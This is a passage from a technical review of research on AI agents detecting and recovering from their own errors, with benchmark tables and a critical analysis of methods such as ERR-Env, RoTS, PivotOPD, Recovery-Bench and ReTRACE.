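The model's attention to images also rose slightly. Average attention per image token, relative to the average over all tokens, rose from 0.340 to 0.358, while the figure for text fell from 2.70 to 2.66. To test whether such a shift matters, the researchers raised the attention to images in the later layers of the untrained model. Its accuracy on the FrozenLake questions rose from 28.9% to 33.9%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 180 questions; if so, the model answered nine more correctly. Raising the attention to text instead lowered accuracy to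 23.3%, which suggests that the direction of the shift matters. In the other environments, raising the attention to images improved accuracy by one to three points.

This is somewhat encouraging for error correction. When an agent fails to react to a visible mistake, the model may already have the information, and training could teach the agent to use it. But the questions in this study don't test whether an agent notices mistakes. The number of holes in FrozenLake and boxes in Sokoban stays the same whatever the agent does, so an agent could count them perfectly and still miss that its last push failed. A more relevant test would show the model images from before and after an action and ask whether the action worked. It would include as many successes as failures, so that a model that always suspects a mistake gets no advantage.

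### When success rates stand in for correction

Researchers sometimes credit reinforcement learning with error correction when they have measured only overall performance. In *LongNav-R1*, Hu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find objects in simulated buildings, first by imitating human demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step based on the remaining distance to the goal. The success rate rose from 64.3% after imitation to 73.0% after reinforcement learning. They attribute the improvement partly to error correction, which the agent could practise because it trained on its own runs.

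Their figures for path length are at least as much evidence of fewer mistakes as of better recovery from them. The efficiency score is the ratio of the shortest path to the path taken for a successful run, and zero for a failed one. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.0% to 44.3%. Dividing this by the success rate shows that the average ratio in successful runs rose from 0.51 to 0.61, so the agent was making shorter detours. An agent that took as many wrong turns as before but recovered from more of them would normally have longer successful routes.

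With an outcome reward alone, success fell to 47.4%, well below the level after imitation. Most of that difference seems to come from the reward, because the agent reached 71.6% with step rewards and a baseline that also ignored the time step.

### An environment that scores repairs

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, measured recovery directly. Their training environment, ERR-Env, simulates a robot arm sorting objects into containers on a table. The agent has four commands: pick, place, home (return the arm to its resting position) and done. The simulator plans the movements and retries failed grasps on its own, so most remaining errors are bad choices rather than clumsy movements.

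After each command, a program written for the task checks whether the task is complete, how much progress the agent has made, which objects it has wrongly moved or grasped, and how many objects the camera can see. The agent receives only a new image and a message about whether the command could run, so it has to find its mistakes by looking at the image.

ERR-Env can save and restore the full state of the table, which lets researchers start different agents from the same point. Their benchmark, ERR-Bench, contains 1,503 such states from tasks that the agent never saw in training. A third are ordinary starting states, a third are intermediate states and a third are error states. The 501 error states consist of equal numbers of three types:

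- **Manipulation:** an object is in the wrong place, such as a fruit on a plate instead of in a tray.
- **Occlusion:** the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the table.
- **Missing target:** an object or container that the task requires isn't there.

All of these errors are planted, and only the manipulation errors closely resemble mistakes the agent might make itself. A missing bottle, for example, requires the agent to change its plan but not to check its own actions for mistakes.

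### Rewards for each turn

The training method, Action-Grouped Turn-GSPO, scores every state $s$ by

$$q(s) = \text{progress}(s) - \text{penalty}(s)$$

and rewards each pick or place by the change in $q$. In one task, the agent has to put a knife in a steamer and a toy cube in a wooden box. Suppose it is already holding the knife, which counts as half a point of progress, and puts it in the box by mistake.

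| Action | $q$ before | $q$ after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the knife in the wooden box | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Picks the knife up again | −1.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Places the knife in the steamer | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

The rewards for a mistake and its repair cancel out, as they do with the potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell. The reward for `home` is the increase in the number of visible objects, and the reward for `done` depends on whether the task is complete. The agent is also rewarded for valid commands, accurate locations for the objects named in its reasoning, and the outcome of the run. Every turn gets the same outcome reward, which has a quarter of the total weight. The other rewards credit each turn only with its own results, so the reward for picking the knife up again doesn't also reinforce putting it in the wrong place.

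The method then computes each advantage by comparing a turn only with others of the same type. Without this grouping, home could look better than pick because it often reveals several objects at once, while a good pick earns half a point. Among home commands, one that reveals nothing looks worse than one that clears a blocked view, which should discourage needless use. The drawback is that the penalty for a mistake and the reward for its repair no longer cancel exactly, because the method scales picks and placements separately.

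Finally, the method corrects the sign of some advantages. A valid pick or place that improves the state gets an advantage of at least +0.02, and one that doesn't gets at most −0.01. A wrong placement in a successful run therefore can't receive positive credit the way the misclick on the Delta site did.

### Recovery and success can move in opposite directions

Wang, Fan and colleagues applied this method to a model with 2 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on example trajectories, some of which included recoveries, and then ran several versions of reinforcement learning from the same starting point. The table gives percentages. Recovery means that the agent resolved the planted error, even if it later failed the task. Strict success means that it finished the task and declared it done without grasping an irrelevant object or misplacing anything. The strict rates for states without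 an error were calculated from the published averages.

| Training | Success, all states | Recovery | Strict success, no planted error | Strict success, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 27.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.0 | 42.5 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Then GRPO with one outcome score per run | 13.9 | 49.7 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| Then the new method without error states | 25.0 | 39.1 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
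| Then the new method with error states | 34.1 | 65.5 | 20.3 | 22.2 |

Reinforcement learning without error states raised success by 6 points but lowered recovery by 3. With a single outcome score per run, success fell by 5 points and recovery rose by 7. One therefore can't infer either measure from the other. The full method improved both, and strict success also rose in states without a planted error.

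Detailed rewards helped far more when they stayed attached to individual turns. Giving the whole run the sum of its turn rewards lowered success to 8.9% and left recovery at 42.1%, about the same as before reinforcement learning. Giving it the average worked better, with 15.9% success and 49.1% recovery. Those results were slightly better than with a single outcome score and the same algorithm (10.9% and 47.1%), but success was still lower than before reinforcement learning. Without penalties for wrong actions, the agent still completed 32.0% of tasks and recovered from 57.1% of planted errors, but strict success over all states was only 2.8%. The agent could repair the planted error and make new ones.

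The results for each type of error show what the average recovery rate hides.

| Training | Manipulation (%) | Occlusion (%) | Missing target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 0.0 | 64.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.0 | 40.7 | 59.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without error states | 28.1 | 28.7 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with error states | 40.1 | 89.2 | 67.1 |

Occlusion accounts for about 70% of the gain in recovery, and for all of the drop when error states were left out. But an agent passes the occlusion test if its next command is `home`, and its prompt tells it to use `home` when something blocks the view. The test therefore measures how reliably the agent follows a rule from its prompt. It doesn't measure how often the agent uses `home` when the view is clear, so it can't rule out a scripted recovery.

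The scores for missing targets are even harder to interpret. The untrained model recovered in 64.7% of these states, compared with 55.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it completed none of the tasks under the strict criterion. An agent can probably get credit for recovering from these states by doing very little.

Manipulation errors provide the best evidence. The agent repaired 45 of 167 after supervised fine-tuning, 47 after reinforcement learning without error states and 67 after reinforcement learning with them. The gap between 47 and 67 is larger than chance would usually produce, so practice in error states seems to teach repairs that ordinary practice doesn't. It is less clear whether the agent recognizes that a mistake has occurred. If it sees a fruit on the wrong plate and knows that fruit belongs in the tray, it can move the fruit without realizing that anything went wrong earlier, much as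 an agent in FrozenLake can play well from any square.

The trained model recovered from errors more often than much larger models, but it completed fewer tasks. Qwen3.8-Max recovered from 57.7% of the errors and completed 55.2% of all tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol recovered from 49.1% and completed 41.0%. The larger models were not trained in ERR-Env and were limited to 500 tokens for reasoning. On manipulation errors, GPT-5.6 Sol's recovery rate of 38.9% was close to the trained model's 40.1%.

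### Other simulators and a real robot

The researchers also tested the agent in two other simulators, RMBench and RoboVoLo, without further training. Reinforcement learning improved progress over supervised fine-tuning alone in all seven kinds of task, for example from 37.0% to 72.8% on tasks that require memory. These figures measure how much of a task the agent completed, not how many errors it repaired. The smallest gain, from 55.0% to 56.7%, was on a task in which a single wrong choice makes success impossible. A small gain there would fit an agent that had mainly learned to recover from errors, but with ten trials per task the result could easily be chance.

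The agent attempted two recovery tasks on a real robot arm, again with ten trials each. Average progress rose from 45% to 55% when a fruit started on the wrong plate, and from 45% to 70% when the bottles named in the instruction were missing. RoboBrain2.5-8B, a larger model built for robots, achieved similar progress, 55% and 72.5%, but grasped or misplaced the wrong objects more often.

The clearest change was in how the agent dealt with a blocked view. After supervised fine-tuning, it moved the arm away in none of 50 such events, although it had done so 40.7% of the time in the simulator. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 37 of 47. The behaviour carries over to a real camera, but the researchers again counted only cases where moving the arm was the right response. Some failures persisted. In one recorded run, the agent couldn't see its target and kept trying to pick it up at the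 same point until the attempt failed.

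## Training agents on examples of recovery

Developers can train agents to imitate examples of recovery instead of waiting for self-correction to emerge from rewards. ERR-Env did this on a small scale before starting reinforcement learning. The risk is that a model trained on corrections of other mistakes may stay poor at correcting its own, as Kumar and colleagues found with single answers. Most recent work therefore starts from mistakes that agents actually make.

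### From a failed run to a training example

Suppose an agent fails the Delta booking because it typed "SEA" into the address bar and never got back to the form. To turn this run into a training example, a program or a second model first finds the turn where the run went wrong. It cuts the record soon after that turn and adds a better continuation, here reopening the Delta page, often with a sentence that names the mistake. A filter then discards examples in which the correction fails or the sentence doesn't match the screen. The rest go into supervised fine-tuning, with the sentence and the corrected action as the target:

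$$-\log \pi(\text{sentence},\, a_{\text{corrected}} \mid g, \tau_{\le 4})$$

The misclick is in the input $\tau_{\le 4}$ but not in the target, so the model learns what to do after a misclick without learning to make one. A reward bonus for repairs makes it harder to teach the recovery without also teaching the mistake.

The idea goes back at least to DAgger, a 2011 method in which a learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. Other models can now find the learner's mistakes, correct them and explain them.

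### A tree of failures and recoveries

Bu and colleagues built such a pipeline, RoTS, for agents that operate Ubuntu and Windows desktops. Three existing agents attempted each of 20,000 tasks four times. RoTS then extended each agent's attempts at a task into a tree over 32 rounds, which brought the total to 68 runs per task for each agent.

One kind of new branch starts from a successful run, at a point where the agent is likely to slip. RoTS chooses the state with the highest score

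$$f_i = (1 - r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{\text{parent}} + 1)}{V_i + 1}}$$

where $r_i$ is the share of the agent's sampled next actions that a critic model judges correct, and $V$ counts how often the search has already branched from a state. The second term steers the search towards neglected states. The other kind of branch starts from a failure. A model compares the failed run with neighbouring branches, picks the step to repair and writes advice, and an agent continues from there with the advice in hand. In one run, the task was already complete when the agent went on to remove English from the computer's languages. The advice was to restore it, and the agent did.

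The advice itself helps only a little. In a test on planted errors, the agent finished 44.3% of tasks without the advice and 46.1% with it.

Critic models then remove wrong steps, and another model sorts the remaining steps. A step counts as reflection only if its reasoning includes a statement that an earlier action was wrong and a statement of intent to correct it, so corrections without both statements count as ordinary steps. The final training set has 800,000 steps, including 80,000 reflection steps. Generating the runs cost about $48,100.

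Fine-tuning on this set raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's completion rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 3.9% to 47.4%. Most of that gain probably comes from ordinary practice. Smaller experiments, each with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100,000 steps, isolate the effect of the recovery examples. The middle columns show results on GUI-RobustEval, the researchers' own benchmark of planted errors.

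| Training data | Notices the planted error (%) | Finishes the task after it (%) | OSWorld success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, no reflection | 15.6 | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| The same, 10% reflection on human errors | 17.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| The same, 10% reflection on agents' errors | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| RoTS runs, no reflection | – | 12.1 | 18.5 |
| RoTS runs, 10% reflection | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 |

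Reflection on agents' errors helped far more than reflection on people's errors, although the two sets may also differ in other ways. Within the RoTS data, adding reflection nearly doubled success after a planted error but raised ordinary task success by only 2.9 points. Recoveries of at most five steps provided most of the benefit, with 20.7% of tasks finished after an error.

The first column warrants some caution because Qwen3-VL-Plus both rewrote the reasoning in the training data and judged whether the trained agent had noticed the error. Its verdicts matched human ones in at least 96% of cases, but that check used three other agents. The success rates don't depend on this judge.

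More reflection isn't always better. When Bu and colleagues raised its share to 30%, OSWorld success fell to 14.8%, below the level without any. A likely reason is that a model trained by imitation announces errors about as often as its training data do in situations that look alike to it. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds of an announcement on the same screen by

$$\frac{0.3/0.7}{0.1/0.9} \approx 3.9$$

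and many of the extra announcements will be false alarms. Even the main model, trained with 10%, sometimes raised them. Once, while shopping for shirts, it took a page that hadn't finished loading for the wrong page and clicked "back" twice, although it could have continued from where it was.

### Actions, words or both

RoTS supplies both a corrected action and a comment on the mistake. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did the same for phone agents, but started with only successful runs. It created mistakes in them by rewriting the goal so that a correct action became a plausible error, or by inserting an action with no effect, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. A model then wrote the next step, including a comment on the mistake. In a later stage, the agent attempted tasks itself. For its first wrong action in each failed run, it was trained on two examples, one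 with the correct action for that turn and one with a repair for the next turn.

On tasks harder than those used in the online stage, the success rate was 14.6% with neither the artificial errors nor the online lessons, 23.6% with the artificial errors alone, and 34.7% with both. The gain from adding the online lessons combines preventing errors with repairing them, so it is unclear how much of that gain comes from better recovery.

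In *CorrectNav*, Yu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to follow spoken-style directions through buildings. Their recovery examples consisted mostly of actions. They ran the trained model on its own training routes and marked the first point where it strayed more than a set distance from the reference path. A planner then computed a route from there through the remaining waypoints. The model also learned to describe the camera images around that point and answer questions about them, but they did not teach it to say that it had gone wrong. They wanted it to react quickly, without long reasoning.

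After one round, the model reached the goal in 63.0% of tests on the R2R-CE benchmark. The success rate was 59.2% without the corrective routes and 60.1% without the image descriptions. Repeating the cycle on the model's new mistakes helped for three rounds and hurt in the fourth.

In *ReflectVLN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added written descriptions to this kind of data. An expert program with access to the map computed each recovery, a vision-language model described it, and a checker repaired or removed descriptions that didn't match. There were about 100,000 of these examples, all from a single round, alongside 1.5 million ordinary ones. One part of their system steers and signals "continue", "sub-goal reached" or "off track" at every step. After an "off track" signal, the other part writes a corrective sub-goal.

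Such a signal would make detection easy to measure, because one could count how often it appears on and off the route. Wang and colleagues didn't report those counts, and they didn't test the system without the recovery examples. They compared it with a version that writes a new sub-goal on a fixed schedule. Updating every 12 steps gave 59.4% success and updating every four steps gave 61.8%, compared with 62.8% for updates on request. A fixed schedule therefore did almost as well as the learned signals, though it needed more than twice as many updates.

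### Hints at decisive mistakes

Imitation and reinforcement learning can also be used at the same time. In *PIVOTOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) first tested whether early mistakes in ALFWorld, the simulated household, inevitably make a run fail. They called a mistake pivotal if it lengthened the shortest remaining solution or made the task impossible, and found one in 59% of failed runs. They then replayed 72 such runs by Qwen3-8B. The agent succeeded in 8% of replays without help, 59% when a perfect player replaced the mistake, and 58% when the mistake stayed and the perfect player took only the next two turns.

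So most of these errors were about as easy to repair as to prevent, but the agent hardly ever tried the right repair. On-policy distillation, a common training method in which a teacher scores every token the student writes as it acts, didn't make the agent try the right repair more often. It reduced the median probability of the wrong action from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the probability of the right action stayed below 1% at every pivotal turn.

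PivotOPD adds a teacher's hints to GRPO-style training. The teacher, usually a larger model, reads each finished run and picks up to five turns where the agent may have gone wrong. It names a better action for each and, where the agent chose differently, also names actions for the next turn or two. A frozen copy of the student receives the named action as a hint. Each token's advantage is the difference the hint makes:

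$$A_\ell = \log \pi(y_\ell \mid c, \text{hint}, y_{<\ell}) - \log \pi(y_\ell \mid c, y_{<\ell})$$

Here $c$ is the record so far and $y_\ell$ is a token of the response. If the hint raises a token's probability from 1% to 90%, the advantage is $\ln 90 \approx 4.5$.

To teach the student to avoid a mistake, this formula rescores the response in which the student made it. To teach recovery, the hinted copy writes a new response from the state after the mistake, and the student trains on that response without seeing the hint. This helps when the student rarely produces the right repair, because the hinted copy produces it often and the student's own samples contain almost nothing to reinforce.

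He and colleagues replayed the same 72 mistakes eight times with each model. The untrained model recovered in 8.3% of replays and the model trained with standard distillation in 20.3%. PivotOPD reached 45.8% with prevention training alone and 72.7% with recovery training added. More than half of PivotOPD's gain over the untrained model therefore came without training on recovery turns, which suggests that much of recovery in ALFWorld consists of choosing good actions from a bad position.

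Overall success gives a different picture. These figures are for a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | ALFWorld success (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a teacher | 42.7 |
| Hints at random turns | 62.6 |
| Recovery only | 64.7 |
| Prevention only | 72.5 |
| Prevention and recovery | 73.7 |

Adding recovery training to prevention raised average success by only 1.2 points, although the prevention-only version had a preventive signal 100 times as strong as the full method's. The effect also varied widely between tasks. Recovery training raised success by about 15 points on tasks with two objects and lowered it by about as much on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp. On WebShop, a shopping simulator, it raised the best validation score by 21.5 points. The method also improved an agent that fixes software bugs by 3.2 points, but that experiment left out recovery training.

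The student learns to act well after a mistake, but the hint does not indicate that a mistake occurred. It describes the teacher's action as reasonable and instructs the copy to reason as if it had found the approach independently. Filters discard any response that mentions the hint. The student therefore imitates reasoning written to justify an action that the teacher had already chosen.

### Priming with wrong solutions

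Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied where such behaviour comes from, using single answers rather than multi-turn tasks. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, they applied identical reinforcement learning to two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models started out poor, but after training Qwen solved about 60% of problems and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

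The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that showed these habits and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when every example showed the habits but ended in a wrong solution. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left it at 30–35%. Llama improved because it learned to check and backtrack, and neither correct answers nor longer output could substitute for these habits.

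During reinforcement learning, the primed models checked their work and backtracked more often, but they set subgoals and worked backwards from the target less often, although the examples had included all four habits. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. If that is right, a rise in self-correction during training doesn't show that the reward created it. Researchers would have to measure how often the model corrected itself before reinforcement learning and find out what its earlier training contained. The same problem affects much of the evidence on agents, because Zhu and colleagues mostly trained Qwen models, and VAGEN and ERR-Env also began with models that had already learned from many examples.

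The result with wrong solutions has two possible explanations. Perhaps the examples taught the model only what checking looks like, and reinforcement learning then made the checks work, since a check is rewarded only if it leads to the right answer. Or perhaps the examples mainly taught the model to keep trying, which is enough in Countdown, where it can compare each result with the target number. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments, such as that a number was too high, and just tried combinations until one worked. An agent usually has no target number to compare with, and its failed attempts may change the environment.

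### A script or the start of detection

An agent that imitates examples of recovery might learn only fixed responses to the kinds of error in those examples. Researchers could check this by leaving one kind of error out of training and testing the agent on it. None of these studies did so; they tested agents on new tasks and in new places instead.

| Method | What the examples supply | What was new in the tests |
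|---|---|---|
| RoTS | Actions and words | Desktop tasks |
| GUI-Reflection | Actions and words | Harder phone tasks; a separate benchmark, AndroidWorld |
| CorrectNav | Actions and image descriptions | Buildings; real offices, homes and a campus |
| ReflectVLN | Actions and words | Buildings |
| PivotOPD | Actions, with reasoning by the student's hinted copy | Household tasks, about half of them in unfamiliar rooms; shopping and search tasks |
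| Priming on Countdown | Words | No other kind of task after priming |

RoTS would suit the missing test well, because Bu and colleagues sort errors into 11 types. One could remove every example of one type, such as working on the wrong file, retrain their 32-billion-parameter model, and see whether it still caught that mistake. The test would also need runs without errors, to count false alarms. The existing model beat the average of five other agents on every type, by 6 to 11 points, but its training runs probably included all the types, and the other agents differed from it in much more than recovery training.

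*GUI-Reflection* offers some evidence for the more hopeful interpretation. Wu and colleagues showed models two consecutive screenshots and a stated purpose, and asked whether the action between them had achieved it.

| Model | Recognizes failure (%) | Recognizes success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on screens | 51.1 | 74.5 |
| After ordinary training on screens | 21.6 | 94.4 |
| After training that included this task | 93.5 | 81.6 |

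Ordinary training made the model assume that actions succeed. The third model had learned to distinguish successes from failures, since a script that always suspected an error would score zero in the last column. The "failures" were artificial, though, because each paired an action that had worked with the stated purpose of a different action. The third model also flagged 18.4% of successful actions as errors. If one action in ten failed, nearly two thirds of the errors it flagged would be false alarms.

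Wu and colleagues also told models which spot on a screen they had wrongly clicked and let them try again. After training on such cases, the model found the right spot within three tries 89.6% of the time, compared with 87.4% for three independent tries. Without that training, the model did worse when told of its mistakes (84.8%) than with independent tries (87.2%). The trained model therefore made slightly better use of its extra tries when told of its mistakes, but it did not have to notice them itself.

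A recovery script learned by imitation may still be a useful start if later training rewards the agent for using it at the right time. The agent needs to encounter errors during that training to practise recovering from them. In ERR-Env, reinforcement learning with step rewards improved on the imitated recoveries only when the training included error states.

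## Tests that plant an error and watch the agent

Comparing how well two agents recover from mistakes is hard when they make different ones. A careful agent may make only mistakes that are difficult to spot, while a careless one may also make many that are obvious from the screen. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the mistake themselves and putting every agent in the same situation just after it.

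The experimenter plants an error by restoring a saved copy of the computer and replaying recorded actions that end in the error. On the Delta site, the replay would click the address bar and type "SEA", and each agent would continue from there with a record of those actions. The experimenter can repeat the test many times and change one thing at a time, such as how long the error has gone unrepaired.

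The drawback is that the agent under test may not have made the mistake itself. That probably makes the error easier to spot, but the agent also lacks the reasoning behind the earlier actions and may not understand their purpose. A planted error could therefore be easier or harder to correct than one of the agent's own.

### Taking over a failed desktop task

Bu and colleagues built their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, from about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on the desktop tasks of OSWorld. Human experts found the action that caused each failure, assigned it to one or more of 11 error types, and fixed any unrelated mistakes that came before it. In the resulting 1,216 test cases, the agent under test takes control 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps after the error. Any steps in between replay the original agent's actions, which go further in the wrong direction. The agent under test sees all the past actions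 in its usual format, as if it had taken them itself.

The benchmark scores awareness and success separately. An agent counts as aware if its first thought after taking over shows it recognized the error, and it succeeds if it goes on to finish the task. The table gives percentages for some of the agents.

| Agent | Success, depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
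| GPT 5.1 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 50.3 |
| RoTS-32B | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 58.8 |

In the second row, GPT 5.1 decides what to do and a small model, Jedi-7B, works out where to click. GPT 5.1 notices about as many errors with this help as without it, but finishes more than twice as many tasks. Its low success on its own therefore reflects poor clicking more than a failure to notice mistakes. Both versions lose about half their success as the detour lengthens from depth 0 to depth 5.

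It isn't clear what depth 0 means, because Bu and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their definition of the test, the agent takes over immediately after the wrong action, but in their description of the experiments, depth 0 contains only correct steps. If the description of the experiments is right, the first column shows how well each agent does without an error, and the drop to the next column shows how much a fresh mistake lowers its score. If the definition is right, the benchmark has no error-free comparison, and a low score may mean only that the agent can't do the task.

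Five leading agents finished an average of 45.4% of tasks after a typing error and 43.1% after a click on the wrong button or menu item, but only 12.7% when the earlier actions had changed the wrong file, slide or range of cells. Bu and colleagues conclude that planning errors are harder to repair than execution errors. This is plausible because a wrong click often has a visible effect, while a clean edit to the wrong file looks fine. But agents may make planning errors mostly on difficult tasks, which they would often fail anyway. Separating the two explanations would require the same agents' success rates on the same tasks without the error.

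### Success without stated awareness

Averaged over the four depths, GUI-Owl-7B finished 15.7% of the tasks but showed awareness of the error in only 5.9%, although noticing an error is supposed to come before recovering from it. Even if it succeeded every time it was aware, at least 62% of its successes came in runs where its first thought didn't mention the error. The figure is still at least 48% without depth 0, where the runs may contain no error. Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 also succeeded more often (40.3% on average) than it showed awareness.

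The awareness score covers only the first thought, and some errors take several steps to show, so the agent may have noticed the error later. It may also have noticed the error without mentioning it, particularly if it learned in training to write little before acting. Or it may have just chosen good actions for the current screen, like the FrozenLake agents that could play well from any square without information about how they got there.

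Counting how often stated awareness and success occur together would help clarify this. If agents succeeded just as often without stating awareness, the statements would be a poor indicator of recovery. As with VABench, it would also help to count false alarms in runs with no error. The judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, scored its own output highest for awareness, but human raters agreed with 97% of its verdicts on that output.

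### The damage and the record of the damage

With a later takeover, the computer's state is further from what it should be, and the agent's context (the text and images it reads before each choice) contains more wrong actions. Bu and colleagues suspect that both contribute to the drop in success.

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an experiment that varies how much a model receives from another model's failed attempt. Letta, a company that builds memory systems for agents, had GPT-4o mini attempt command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark and kept the runs that failed. Other models then took over. In some trials they received only the altered files and settings, and in others they also received either a summary of GPT-4o mini's actions or the full record.

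The altered environment alone lowered the scores. Adding the summary lowered them further, and adding the full record gave the worst results. The record apparently misled the models more often than it informed them, even though it showed what the earlier agent had tried. The models may have trusted the earlier commands or continued a bad plan, and the record came from a weaker model. This is also a problem for self-correction, because an agent's own mistakes are always in its context, though its own record might mislead it to a different degree.

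The five models in the test solved an average of 11.2% of the tasks when they took over after a failed attempt, compared with 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start. Part of this gap may arise because Recovery-Bench includes only tasks that GPT-4o mini failed, which are probably harder than average. The models' ranking also differed between the two conditions. Claude 4 Sonnet came first from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third after a failed attempt, while GPT-5 scored 20.2% from a clean start and came first in recovery. The conference paper, *Recovery-Bench*, also reports this reversal for GPT-5. These changes in ranking suggest that success from a clean start is a poor guide to recovery, although some of them could arise because the models find different tasks hard.

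### When repeated runs agree because they all fail

Researchers can also use saved failures to compare ways of recovering, such as retrying the last operation, checking the current result, or handing the task to a new agent. They try each one from the same state and repeat the comparison. If the same option keeps doing best, the result seems dependable.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, show how this can go wrong. They took 12 failed states from Recovery-Bench and tried each of these three options eight times per state with each of three versions of GPT-5.6, making 864 attempts in total. They then checked whether the same option, or the same tied options, came out best in independent sets of attempts.

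With one attempt per option, the comparisons for the version called Luna agreed 85.4% of the time. But when Xu and colleagues tested the winning options on fresh attempts, only 1.4% succeeded. In every comparison that agreed, all three options had failed both times, so they tied for best with a score of zero. This happens easily when success is rare. If each option fails 98% of the time, all six attempts in two comparisons fail with probability

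$$0.98^6 \approx 0.89$$

and the two comparisons then agree perfectly on a three-way tie.

More attempts break some of the ties, which lowers agreement even though the agent gets no worse. With four attempts per option, Luna's agreement dropped to 66.7% while its success stayed at 1.4%. Choosing the model and option with the highest agreement gave 1.3% success, compared with 6.5% when choosing by highest average score.

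The problem isn't limited to ties at zero. If option A succeeds 90% of the time and option B 80%, then in a single comparison A alone succeeds with probability $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, B alone succeeds with probability $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, and the remaining 74% are ties. The probabilities are the same if A succeeds only 20% of the time and B 10%, since A alone then succeeds with probability $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ and B alone with probability $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. Xu and colleagues proved that the match holds for any number of attempts. A record of which option won therefore can't be used to distinguish a recovery method that nearly always works from one that nearly always fails.

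They recommend publishing success rates alongside agreement, as well as the share of comparisons in which everything failed. This criticism applies to anyone who uses agreement as evidence that a recovery method works. It doesn't undermine Letta's scores, because Letta reports success rates. The 1.4% is also a poor estimate of how well GPT-5.6 Luna recovers, because in 487 of the 864 attempts across the three models, the model failed to follow the experiment's protocol and the checker never examined its work.

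### Returning to an earlier state

Bang and colleagues designed ReTRACE, a test in which the agent starts from its own work. They collect an agent's successful runs, replay each run's actions three times, and keep the run only if all three replays succeed. Otherwise, a later failure might come from an unreliable program rather than the agent. They then stop a run at some point and prompt the same model to take the task off course, for one step in most tests and five in others. If the checker confirms that the task is now unfinished or wrong, the agent takes over and tries to continue.

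This partly answers the objection to using other agents' errors, since the style and habits are the agent's own. But the model went off course because the experimenters told it to, not because it misunderstood anything. A model that can recover from a deliberate detour might still fail to notice mistakes it makes unintentionally.

The score depends on whether the agent restores the state before the detour. If $\hat{s}$ is the state it reaches, $s^*$ the earlier state, and $a_k, \dots, a_T$ the rest of the original successful actions, recovery requires

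$$\text{replay}(\hat{s};\, a_k, \dots, a_T) \text{ succeeds} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{similarity}(\hat{s}, s^*) \ge 0.99$$

where the similarity is between screenshots. The replay can reveal damage that the screen doesn't show, and the screenshots catch cases in which the original actions happen to work from a different state.

To check these criteria, Bang and colleagues asked human raters about cases where ReTRACE and a simpler method disagreed. The raters sided with ReTRACE in 82% of its disagreements with replay alone and 63% of those with screenshots alone. They sided with it in only 54% of its disagreements with GPT-5.4, which is indistinguishable from chance with 50 cases. ReTRACE therefore improves on either criterion alone, but hasn't been shown to judge better than a strong model.

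Agents rarely restored the earlier state when they weren't asked to go back. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open-weight agent in the study, had an average restoration rate below 1% in the main tests. The next table gives restoration rates on OSWorld, averaged over three sets of cases, for limits of 2, 4, 5 and 10 steps.

| Agent | 2 steps (%) | 4 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) | 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
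| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 7.8 |

Three of the agents did worse with more steps. Bang and colleagues take this as a sign that extra steps don't solve the problem, but their scoring offers a simpler explanation. They examine the state after the agent's last step. An agent might reopen the Delta page on its second step, carry on with the booking, and be looking at a list of flights by the tenth. That list doesn't match the earlier state, so the test counts a failure. An agent that repairs the error without returning to the earlier state also gets no credit. The low figures therefore show that agents seldom end at the earlier state, though they may still have repaired their errors.

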